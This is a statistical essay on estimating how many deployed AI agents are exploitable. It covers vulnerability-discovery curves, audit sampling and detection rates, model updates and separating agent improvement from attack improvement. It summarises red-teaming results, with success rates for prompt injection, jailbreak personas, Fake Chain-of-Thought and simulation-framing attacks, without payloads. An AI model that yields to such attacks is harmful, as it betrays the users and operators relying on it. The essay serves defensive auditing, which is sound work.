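In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, to determine when each reported flaw was introduced. Over seven and a half years, researchers and developers reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the version released at the start of the study. Ozment and Schechter fitted their models only to those 87, because the models assume a fixed number of flaws and new code keeps adding more. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study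 to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would explain.

They tried seven growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model had acceptable fit and predictive accuracy. Under that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42. They also report the model's estimate that 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities had been found. This percentage is hard to interpret because a logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so the model implies no total number of vulnerabilities. The formula for Goel-Okumoto, an exponential model, would give a total of 58² / (58 − 28), or about 112, but exponential models did not fit these data.

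In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They also found that both programs became more secure with age, though today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

Ozment nevertheless criticized the models. In *Software Security Growth Modeling* (2005), he fitted seven of them to 54 months of reports on an earlier OpenBSD version. They passed the tests only after he left out discoveries that depended on other discoveries. Someone who notices a new kind of mistake often searches for it elsewhere and reports several flaws within days, so the reports are not independent. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2007), Ozment argued that most work in the field was theoretically unsound, particularly in assuming that discoveries are independent.

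Even the counts of vulnerabilities are uncertain. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) describes a Firefox flaw that has one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US National Vulnerability Database. A curve fitted to advisories can therefore differ from one fitted to database entries. *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) reports errors in the national database's lists of affected Chrome versions. The database dated nearly all the vulnerabilities to the browser's first versions, which would make flaws look older than they are. Rescorla's incomplete version lists had the opposite effect.

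In their main study, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), Nguyen and Massacci tested eight models on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. Earlier researchers had usually fitted a curve once, to all their data. Nguyen and Massacci refitted each model over time and checked its forecasts for the next three, six or twelve months.

Two of the eight models fitted so badly that they were rejected. For the first 12 months after release, a straight line gave the best forecasts. From month 13 to month 36, Alhazmi and Malaiya's S-curve did best. The Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models were adequate for the first year at most, and only for forecasts three months ahead. Most deployed agents are young software, for which the straight line is the most accurate model, but a straight line has no upper limit and so can't estimate how many flaws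 are left.

### Effort instead of calendar time

Reliability engineers can often measure time in hours of use, because ordinary users supply a fairly steady stream of inputs and trigger faults by chance. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, asked whether security could have similar measures, such as the rate of breaches under given conditions of attack. They argued that these measures should replace time with the effort attackers put in. Attackers choose their inputs to cause a breach. A flaw that one request in a billion would trigger may never affect an ordinary user, but an attacker who reads the code could find it in an afternoon. A system can run for years without a breach because nobody has tried to attack it.

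Measuring discoveries per month rather than per hour of testing can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a team finds 20 new exploits in each of three months, while its testing time grows from 100 hours to 200 and then 400. The monthly rate is constant and gives no sign that the flaws are running out, but the hourly rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05, which suggests that new ones are getting harder to find. Monthly discoveries can also fall because half the team has left, which could be mistaken for a sign that few flaws remain.

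Most of the vulnerability data described above don't include a measure of effort. Ozment and Schechter note that reports don't record how many people examined the software, for how long or with what skill. The fall in OpenBSD reports could therefore partly reflect declining interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for Mozilla and the web server Tomcat, the number of vulnerability fixes changed in proportion to the number of people committing them. A single person can also distort the counts. The Register (2006) expected unusually many Internet Explorer flaws that July because one researcher had decided to publish a browser bug every day.

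Auditors of agents can do better because they can log every attempt, but there is no obvious unit for comparing one attacker's effort with another's. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports the tokens (the units of text that language models process) and money an automated attacker used for each vulnerability it confirmed in simulated agents. In one set of tests, the attacker used about 135,000 tokens per vulnerability when it ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash and 194,000 when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini used fewer tokens but cost more, at $0.51 per vulnerability compared with $0.23 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

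Hours are a particularly poor unit for measuring testing by automated attackers, since ten copies can do ten hours' work in one hour. The wait for a discovery also depends on the model provider. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs of language models attacking the same target. Every model typically reached its first exploit in about 30 seconds. Claude fully succeeded in 61% of its runs, and would have done so in more if Anthropic's servers had not been overloaded during part of the experiment. When discoveries are counted per hour, an overload at the provider makes the target look more secure.

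How much a human tester finds in an hour depends on experience. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found that the time until someone discovers the first vulnerability in a new release depends mainly on attackers' familiarity with the system. If a team learns as it works, its discovery rate falls more slowly than the number of remaining flaws, and the Goel-Okumoto estimate of total flaws will be too high.

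### When the target is an agent

The growth models assume that each discovery leads to a complete repair. In conventional software, a patch can remove the faulty line, but repairs to agents often only make an attack less likely to work. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three language models. Repairs that targeted the specific conditions that had made attacks possible reduced the average success rate on held-out attack tasks from 76% to 35%. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would still have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

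Partial repairs also make the curve ambiguous. If the team ignores repeat exploits of recorded flaws, the curve can level off while the agent remains exploitable through every one of them. Counting each repeat as a new discovery has the opposite problem, because the curve may never level off. It is better to count new flaws and repeat exploits separately and to retest old exploits at regular intervals, especially since a model update can reverse a repair.

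Automated attackers make it harder to assume that the rate of discovery depends only on the flaws left to find. An attacker built by He and colleagues works in rounds, using the results of each to choose the next tests. It also stores strategies from earlier runs, which raised its success rate on one benchmark from 45% to 52%.

The search strategy matters even more. The full system built by He and colleagues found 96 distinct vulnerabilities, counting each combination of consequence, method and place of injection as one. A version that only looked for new kinds of vulnerability found 81, and a version that only followed up its initial ideas found 24. An auditor using the last version could see discoveries stop after 24 and conclude that the agents were nearly free of flaws.

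A new attack method can speed up discoveries again after they have slowed. On simulated agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, a new system that He and colleagues tested succeeded in 16% to 54% of attempts, depending on the benchmark, the agent's design and the model behind the attacker. Three other attackers they tested succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, although two of them are published tools that had worked well on older models. Part of the gap exists because the new system also wrote the user's request, while the published tools had to work with fixed requests. An outsider who plants an email usually can't choose what the user asks next. But a growth curve fitted to the older tools' results would have forecast almost no further discoveries by anyone.

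In the earlier example, suppose that a new method becomes available at 200 hours and can find 40 exploits that the old methods could not, at the same rate b. By 300 hours, the old methods are expected to have found 53 exploits and the new one about 20, for a total of about 73, while the two original forecasts were 53 and 55. The team could not have predicted the additional exploits from the first 200 hours of data, because a growth model forecasts only what the methods that produced its data will find.

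The totals in recent red-teaming studies are useful for comparing tools but not detailed enough to fit these models. Mao and colleagues report 117 "vulnerability concepts", or explanations of why attacks work, from 1,228 attempts. That is about one per ten attempts, but the attempts cover 18 combinations of test scenario, model and agent, so they don't form a single curve. The concepts also fall into only eight families, some of which recur in many combinations.

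The counting rule would also make discoveries seem to slow down near the end of a search, even if they had not. A concept counts only after at least three confirmations, and each search stops after at most 100 attempts, so a concept that first appears at attempt 99 can't qualify. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, but a single average can't show whether the rate is falling. To show that, auditors would need to publish the attempt at which each new flaw first appeared and the rule for treating two findings as the same.

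### Uses of the curve

A discovery curve is most useful for deciding whether to continue a test. Alhazmi and Malaiya note that the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models can give similar short-term forecasts even though they diverge later. If testing in the example costs $200 an hour, the next 100 hours would cost $20,000, or about $2,700 per new exploit according to Goel-Okumoto and $2,000 according to Musa-Okumoto. A developer willing to pay $5,000 to find an exploit before an attacker does should continue, whichever model is right.

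The models' estimates differ more on when to stop testing. If the team plans to stop when discoveries fall below one every 20 hours, that point comes at about 306 hours under Goel-Okumoto and about 562 under Musa-Okumoto. The team can avoid choosing between them by testing in blocks of 50 or 100 hours and checking the observed rate after each. A low rate might still mean the team has run out of ideas, so it makes sense to try a different attacker before stopping. The Good-Turing estimate is another useful check.

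Curves can also help compare two releases of the same agent if the attacker, the budget and the counting rule are the same. Suppose equally skilled teams find 30 exploits in 100 hours on the old release and 12 in 100 hours on the new one. The discovery rate for the new release is 40% of the rate for the old one, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 78%. The interval would be wider if discoveries came in bursts, as Ozment found they do. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the total number of exploits, but it would be misleading if the developers had trained the new release to resist that particular attacker.

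For one agent, the curve gives some information about how exploitable it remains after repairs. If the team in the example completely fixes all 45 exploits, the chance that an equally capable attacker finds another within ten hours is about 63% under the Goel-Okumoto model and 69% under the Musa-Okumoto model.

The curve estimates the number of exploits, not E, the number of exploitable agents. Goel-Okumoto predicts that 15 exploits are still undiscovered, but they all belong to the agent under test, which the team knew was exploitable once they found the first exploit. Pooling exploits from many agents doesn't give E either, since one agent can have many exploits.

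A team could instead plot the number of agents it has broken. If it attacked a random sample of 100 agents and broke 30 in the first 100 hours and 15 more in the next 100, the Goel-Okumoto curve would level off at 60 agents. The Musa-Okumoto curve would reach 103 agents by 1,600 hours, which is more than the sample contains, so the model needs an upper limit, like the curves of prevalence by number of attempts. The team would then have an estimate of P but would still need N to calculate E.

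## When models, agents and attacks change

Every estimate of E applies to one date. By a later date, the number has become

new E = old E
 − exploitable agents that have shut down
 + exploitable agents that have launched
 − agents that have stopped being exploitable
 + agents that have become exploitable

Four kinds of change move these terms, and each does something different to an old audit.

When agents launch and shut down, N changes. P changes too if the new agents are more or less secure than the ones that shut down. Some of the agents described in an old audit are then no longer deployed.

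When a provider or operator replaces the model inside an agent, N stays the same, but any earlier result can become wrong in either direction. Editing an agent's prompt or tools can do the same, but it usually affects one agent at a time, while a new model can affect thousands on the same day.

Better attacks can change the audit result only for agents that passed. An agent that an auditor broke in March is still exploitable in September if nobody has changed it, because attackers can still use the March attack. Old lists of broken agents therefore stay valid longer than old lists of safe ones. This difference is larger when the audit defines the attacker as anyone who uses published methods, which improve every month, than when it limits the attacker to 500 specific prompts.

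### Servers that vanished and servers the scan missed

Of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla's third scan confirmed, 193 were missing from the fourth, three days later. Padilla calls this 41.6% churn and attributes it to short-lived deployments, such as website previews, automated tests and developers' laptops. But a scan can also miss a server that is still running.

Let s be the chance that a server survives the three days, and c the chance that the later scan finds a surviving server. The expected share found again is s × c, and the observed share was 271 / 464, or 58%. This is consistent with full survival and 58% detection, or with 65% survival and 90% detection. Scanning more servers would not separate s from c, because two scans only estimate their product.

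A third scan does help. The ecologists' method for this is the Cormack-Jolly-Seber model, which dates from 1964 and 1965 and allows animals to arrive and leave between surveys. For a server found in the first of three scans, the chances of two later histories are:

found in both later scans: s₁ × c₂ × s₂ × c₃
missed in the second, found in the third: s₁ × (1 − c₂) × s₂ × c₃

Here s₁ and s₂ are the survival chances over the two gaps, and c₂ and c₃ are the detection chances in the second and third scans. Dividing the first line by the sum of both lines leaves only c₂. Any server found in the third scan must have existed during the second, so the share of these servers that the second scan found estimates its detection rate.

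Suppose Padilla had scanned again after three more days, with survival and detection unchanged:

| | Full survival, 58% detection | 65% survival, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Found in run 4 and again in run 5 | 158 | 158 |
| Missing from run 4 but back in run 5 | 113 | 18 |
| Estimated detection in run 4 | 58% | 90% |

The number of servers that come back distinguishes between the two explanations. It also changes the estimate of N, which is the number found divided by the detection rate. For run 4, the estimate is about 507 under the first explanation, the same as the two-list estimate, and about 329 (296 / 0.9) under the second. Neither figure includes servers that the program could never find.

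After three scans, s₂ and c₃ still can't be estimated separately, because they appear only as a product. A fourth scan would separate them, but the same problem would then apply to the interval between the third and fourth scans, so analysts always know least about the most recent change.

Padilla ran four scans but does not report which servers appeared in which combination of them, so the published totals allow only a partial check of whether servers stayed online at the same address. Of the 640 servers, 151 appeared in run 1 or run 2 but in neither later run. Run 1 found 72 servers, so at least 79 of the 140 servers in run 2 (56%) were missing from both later runs. If every server had survived and run 4 had detected 58% of them, no more than about 42% should have been missing from both. Some servers must have shut down or moved to new addresses, unless run 2 happened to find servers that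 were unusually hard to find again.

The small number of new servers is evidence of slower turnover. If a third or more of all servers vanished every three days and the total held steady, at least a third of run 4's servers would have been new, but only 25 of the 296 (8%) had not been in run 3. Perhaps the total was falling, new servers take more than three days to reach the sources that the program searches, or run 4 missed many servers that still existed.

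A simpler design is to scan twice within an hour and repeat the pair of scans three days later. Hardly any servers shut down within the hour, so the overlap between the two scans in a pair gives the detection rate, and the change between pairs gives the survival rate over the three days. Ecologists call this the robust design. It overstates the detection rate if some servers always block the scanner, because those servers are missing from both scans in a pair.

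The Cormack-Jolly-Seber model treats a laptop that was asleep during the middle scan as present but undetected. This is correct for counting the agents that exist, but not for counting those an attacker could have reached that day. A server that moves to a new address looks like one departure and one arrival.

### Is it still the same model?

An operator can change an agent's model, but the provider can also change it without the operator doing anything. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions using a popular jailbreak that has the model play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%. Without the jailbreak, the share answered fell from 21% to 5% for GPT-4 but rose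 from 2% to 8% for GPT-3.5.

They also tested an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. When the agent used GPT-4, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% after an update, partly because the March version often ignored the output format that the agent's software required. Invalid commands fail whether they serve the user or an attacker, so an update like this could make an agent both more useful and more exploitable.

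Some differences between versions are due to randomness. To measure this, Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 version twice on a set of opinion questions. Answers changed on 2.8% of questions between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs, compared with 27% between versions. An auditor who compares two dates needs a similar baseline. More frequent testing also helps to date a change. *ChatLog* (2023), for example, put the same questions to ChatGPT daily and monthly.

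Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a statistical test. A tester sends the same prompts to a reference and to the service under test. The reference can be an open model's published weights, or the same service at an earlier date. The tester then scores each pair of replies to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they match, and calculates

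(average within the reference) + (average within the service) − 2 × (average between them)

If nothing has changed, this should be close to zero. To see how far from zero it could be by chance alone, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time.

With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. It was almost certain to detect a swap for a different model, unless both models were from the Llama family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per service, and flagged 11. At the 5% significance level they used, they would expect to flag one or two by chance alone.

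An auditor could run the same test on an agent's replies, as long as the documents and web pages the agent reads stay the same. The test would detect edits to the prompt as well as changes of the model, but it couldn't tell them apart or show whether resistance to attack had changed. It is best used to trigger a retest. The threshold has to be strict, because a daily test at the 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year.

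The model named in an agent's settings may not be the one it runs on. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial services that offer well-known models and found that one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave measurably different outputs from the official versions. Official services can also switch models during a task. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, some tasks in a test of agents switched from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 partway through, and the change appeared in a separate log event rather than in the response.

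Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on an injection benchmark fell back to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 fallback runs and four of the 5,471 others. Anthropic concludes that the fallback does not weaken resistance on this benchmark, but five successes are too few to show much. The figures for Fable 5 are better evidence because attacks on it succeeded far more often, at rates of 1.13% with the fallback and 1.43% without.

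### Newer versions are not always safer

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran the same 2,679 attacks on two generations of Google's model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

This comparison favours the newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, because the collection includes attacks that contestants had already used successfully on the older one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the collection has at most nine attacks per scenario from each model, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model again, its rate without them would be at least 36%, compared with at most 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, so tailoring the attacks to the older model can't fully explain the improvement.

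OpenAI's models have also improved against known attacks. TechRepublic reports that a technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the automated attacker that used this technique, so the drop is weak evidence of how well the model resists techniques it was not trained on.

*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, concludes that newer or more capable models are not consistently more robust. As an example, it cites attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano. These rates support the point about capability, since the smallest model did best, but not the point about newer models, since GPT-5.4 did better than the older GPT-5. A better example of a recent model doing badly is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest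 rate in the benchmark at 41.9%, above the much older GPT-4o-mini at 33.8%.

The clearest case of a newer model version doing worse than its predecessor involves jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compared three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two attack methods and the same panel of judges. The attack success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Most of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from one-shot persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

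The attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacker model, though, so some of the increase may be due to better attacks. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 too would have shown how much.

Moving an agent from Opus 5 to the slightly newer Fable 5.1 can also make it safer against some injection attacks and more vulnerable to others. On Gray Swan's benchmark of existing attacks, an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. But when an automated attacker refined its injections against coding agents, 9.26% of attempts succeeded on Fable 5.1 and 2.68% on Opus 5. That attacker broke 31 of 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5.

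### Thousands of agents on one model

Agents that share a model tend to fail together and improve together, which limits how much an audit can learn by testing many of them. If an audit tests m agents on each model, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of agents on the same model. It is 0 if the choice of model makes no difference and 1 if all agents on a model give the same result. If half of all agents are exploitable and ρ is 0.1, the share of exploitable agents on each model typically differs from the average by about 16 percentage points.

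Suppose an audit tests 1,200 agents, 200 on each of six models, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the sample gives about as much information as 57 independent agents (1,200 / 20.9). The 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points instead of 3.

| Similarity ρ | Design effect | 1,200 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 401 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 57 |
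| 0.3 | 60.7 | 20 |
| 1 | 200 | 6 |

Testing more agents on the same six models adds little precision. With ρ at 0.1, even a million agents would have an effective sample size of no more than 6 / 0.1, or 60. Spreading the original 1,200 evenly over twelve models would raise it to 110. An uneven split would lower it. If half of the 1,200 ran on one of the six models and the rest were split equally among the other five, the effective sample size would be about 33.

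These figures apply when the six models stand in for others, such as models the audit left out or next month's versions. But if every agent in the target population runs on one of the six, the auditor can treat each model as a stratum and weight it by its share of agents. The differences between models then cause no sampling error, and 1,200 tests can be as precise as 1,200 independent tests, or slightly more so. The same audit can therefore give a precise estimate for today's agents but a very imprecise one after the next round of updates.

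Two agents that run on the same model may differ in exploitability because they read untrusted text through different channels. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested injections in a tool's output and in its description, and found that in nearly half of all pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the injection was. It therefore makes sense to group agents by channel as well as by model.

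Different models also share weaknesses. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that when an injection hijacked GPT-5 on a task, it also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average. Injections that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1 hijacked other models only 39.1% of the time. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one family of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attack like that could raise the rate for all six models in an audit at once, and adding more models to the sample would not average out the increase.

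A single model update can also change E in a day. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 agents run on one model, and 60% of those are exploitable. If the provider installs an update that cuts this share to 20%, E falls by 1,600 that day, even if no operator changes anything. An update that makes the model easier to exploit could raise E by as much.

### Audits designed to follow change

Retesting the same agents is the most precise way to measure change. Suppose an auditor tests 300 random agents every quarter, about 40% are exploitable, and the correlation between an agent's results in successive quarters is 0.7. The 95% margin of error on the change is 4.3 percentage points if the auditor retests the same 300 agents, compared with 7.8 for a new sample each time.

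A fixed group of audited agents gradually stops representing the population, because it loses agents that shut down and never gains new ones. Auditing can also make the group safer than untested agents, since an auditor who breaks an agent will normally tell the operator, who may fix it.

Statistical agencies use rotating panels for similar problems in labour surveys. If the auditor keeps 200 agents each quarter and replaces 100 with a random sample of the current population, the margin of error is 5.7 points. Comparing agents that have just joined the panel with agents of similar age that joined earlier gives some idea of how much the testing itself has changed the results.

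To know what changed between two tests, auditors need to log more than the model's name. At a minimum, the log should include:

- the exact model version, and any other model that answered during the task
- the settings, including whether the model reasons before it answers
- the agent's prompt, or a fingerprint of it if the operator won't share it
- the tools, their descriptions and the versions of the MCP servers behind them

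Gray Swan gave the correct model names but labelled some earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking" when the models had been using extended reasoning. A new default had switched this on unless the tester explicitly switched it off. Anthropic corrected the results in September.

Tools can change even within a session. Padilla's testing program requests a server's list of tools twice, typically 30 seconds apart, and reports any server whose tools changed without the notification MCP provides for. An auditor could make the same comparison between quarterly tests, and should include the tools' descriptions, since the model reads those too.

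Auditors can use their budget better by retesting after model releases than by following a calendar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the one for Fable 5.1 are only 39 days apart, so quarterly results can be out of date for much of the quarter. When a provider announces a new version, the auditor can retest only the agents that use it. In the example with 4,000 agents on one model, retesting 50 random ones after the update would measure the new rate to within about 11 percentage points, or 440 agents. Auditors can use the test from Gao and colleagues to decide when to retest for unannounced changes.

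### Better agents or better attacks?

If an audit finds 40% of agents exploitable in March and 30% in September, the agents may have improved slightly, or they may have improved a lot while attacks improved too. To find out, the auditor needs to keep the March attacks and run them in September alongside a new set. Ideally, the auditor also runs the new set on the agents as they were in March:

| | March attacks | September attacks |
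|---|---|---|
| March agents | 40% | 60% |
| September agents | 15% | 30% |

The agents improved by 25 points against the March attacks and by 30 against the September ones. Better attacks added 20 points on the March agents and 15 on the September ones. Neither pair has a better claim than the other, so the usual solution is to average. Write P₁₂ for the March agents under September attacks, and so on, with the agents' date first. Then

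effect of agents = ½ × [(P₂₁ − P₁₁) + (P₂₂ − P₁₂)]
effect of attacks = ½ × [(P₁₂ − P₁₁) + (P₂₂ − P₂₁)]

The two effects always add up to the total change. Here they are −27.5 and +17.5 points, which gives −10.

The top-right cell is the hardest to fill. The old agents must still be running when the new attacks exist, but providers withdraw old models and operators overwrite old prompts. An auditor who learns that a model is about to be withdrawn can run the latest attacks on it first. If that isn't possible, the auditor can still measure how much the agents have improved against the March attacks.

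Gray Swan's benchmark is a real example. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives results from July, and Anthropic's September system card gives results on a larger set of attacks. These are the success rates for 15 attempts:

| Model | July test | September test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
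| Fable 5.1 | not reported | 1.0% |

The new test raised Fable 5's rate by 3.7 points, and switching to Fable 5.1 then lowered it by 5.5. Comparing Fable 5 in July with Fable 5.1 in September therefore shows a fall of only 1.8 points. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6 rests partly on a new benchmark, so it has the same problem unless the company ran both models on that benchmark.

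The rate on the new test was about 2.3 times as high for Fable 5 and 2.4 times as high for Opus 5. If the same factor holds for Opus 4.8, its rate would have been about 13% in September. Price statisticians make a similar adjustment when they replace the basket of goods in an index. The factor reflects everything that changed in the test, not only better attacks.

Auditors should rerun old attacks on the old version as well as the new one, to get a baseline. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. If 50% of the old attacks work again on the old version and 30% work on the new one, the improvement is 20 percentage points, not 70. Old attacks also become less informative over time, because developers train new models to resist published attacks. Auditors should search as much for the new set of attacks as they did for the old set, since otherwise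 the extra searching will look like progress in attack methods.

The same approach works for E. Suppose the number of agents grew from 10,000 to 15,000 while prevalence fell from 40% to 30%, so that E rose from 4,000 to 4,500. Multiplying the growth in N by the average prevalence, and each change in prevalence by the average N, gives

more agents: 5,000 × 35% = +1,750
better agents: 12,500 × −27.5% ≈ −3,440
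better attacks: 12,500 × 17.5% ≈ +2,190

The sum is 500. "Better agents" includes both repairs to existing agents and the replacement of old agents with different ones. A rotating panel can separate the two because it follows some agents from one date to the next and also samples new agents.

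## One estimate worked from start to finish

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many agents were exploitable on a given day. The attacker can email an agent's user, wants the agent to forward private messages, and has 100 attempts at each agent. The numbers in this example are invented.

The population has 1,000 popular agents and 99,000 others. An auditor draws 200 at random from each group, and every operator cooperates. The test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, so the Rogan-Gladen correction subtracts 0.02 from the share of agents flagged in each group and divides the result by 0.78.

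| Group | Agents | Flagged | Corrected share | Exploitable agents | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1,000 | 60 of 200 | 36% | 359 | 90% |
| Other | 99,000 | 120 of 200 | 74% | 73,615 | 10% |
| Total | 100,000 | | 74% | 73,974 | 100% |

The estimate of E is about 74,000. Without the correction, it would have been 59,700. An auditor who tested only popular agents and applied the 36% rate found there to all agents would have reported 36,000.

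Weighting agents by use changes the estimate a lot. If exploitable agents get as much use as the others in their group, they account for about 40% of all use (0.9 × 36% + 0.1 × 74%).

A regulator who has to notify operators needs the 74,000 count. Someone who wants to know how often people rely on an exploitable agent needs the 40% figure. A model provider with time to help only a few operators should start with the popular agents. The 359 exploitable ones among them are 0.5% of all exploitable agents, but fixing them would remove about 81% of the exposed use. The 36,000 figure doesn't help with any of these decisions.

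### How wide the interval should be

If the error rates and the number of agents were exactly right, the only uncertainty would come from which agents the auditor happened to draw. The 95% margin of error would be about 8,600 agents, nearly all of it from the larger group.

But the error rates are estimates too. Suppose the auditor had caught 40 of 50 planted exploitable agents and cleared 98 of 100 planted safe ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of a corrected share as

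[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where q is the flagged share, n is the number of agents tested, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of planted safe and exploitable agents. For the larger group, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00120, 0.00001 and 0.00177. Uncertainty about sensitivity therefore matters more than the luck of the draw, and uncertainty about specificity hardly matters.

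At low prevalence, specificity matters most. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, re-examined a survey in which 50 of 3,330 Californians tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The survey reported a prevalence range of 2.5% to 4.2%. The test had correctly returned negative results for 399 of 401 samples known to be negative, so its false positive rate could have been high enough to explain all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter's interval was 0 to 1.8%, without adjusting for who took part. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) used the same survey to show that approximate variance formulas can miss part of the uncertainty in such cases.

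Gelman and Carpenter treat prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as unknowns and weight each combination by how well it predicts all the test results. This excludes impossible values, such as a prevalence above 100%. The table applies this approach to the example, assuming at the start that every prevalence is equally likely. The first row uses the simple margin of 8,600, and each later row adds a source of uncertainty to those above it. The middle column gives the approximate margin from each source alone.

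| Source of uncertainty | Margin from this source alone | Interval for E so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents the auditor drew | ±8,600 | 65,000 to 83,000 |
| Error rates measured on 150 planted agents | ±10,600 | 63,000 to 91,000 |
| Number of other agents, between 79,000 and 119,000 | ±14,900 | 56,000 to 98,000 |
| Real flaws harder or easier to find than planted ones | ±18,600 | 53,000 to 102,000 |

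The last row assumes that the sensitivity for real flaws typically differs from the sensitivity for planted ones by 10 percentage points. This widens the interval more than any other single source of uncertainty would. The upper end can exceed 100,000 because the number of agents is uncertain.

Ten points may be too optimistic. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, found that VirusTotal caught 21.6% of its full collection but 87.9% of the 703 skills found in the wild. An analyst who corrected a real-world scan with the lower figure would overstate prevalence about fourfold. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that caught 120 of 130 vulnerable MCP servers and flagged none of 130 others. The ten it missed had kinds of flaws it does not yet model, so its sensitivity would be lower where those flaws are more common.

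A hierarchical model can estimate how much sensitivity varies from one setting to another, but it needs many validation studies. Gelman and Carpenter had only three for sensitivity. With weak assumptions about the variation, their upper limit on prevalence rose to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. A stronger assumption lowered it to 2.1%. Validation data for agents are also limited. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), for example, measured its scanner's sensitivity on 52 skills from only eight repositories. Splitting the population into finer groups is risky too. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) warns that weakly constrained adjustments for group differences can bias the estimated prevalence.

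The range for the number of agents is probably too narrow as well. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March, the same month Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412. Growth or different ways of collecting skills may explain the gap. If the regulator knew the number of other agents only to within a factor of two, E could be from 37,000 to 148,000 before allowing for any other error. The 40% share of use would not change, provided the usage figures were right. Its interval is about 31% to 49%, allowing for sampling error and the measured error rates.

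Here is how the results change with sensitivity alone:

| Sensitivity | Popular agents exploitable | Other agents exploitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | over 100% | impossible |
| 0.6 | 48% | 100% | 99,500 |
| 0.7 | 41% | 85% | 84,900 |
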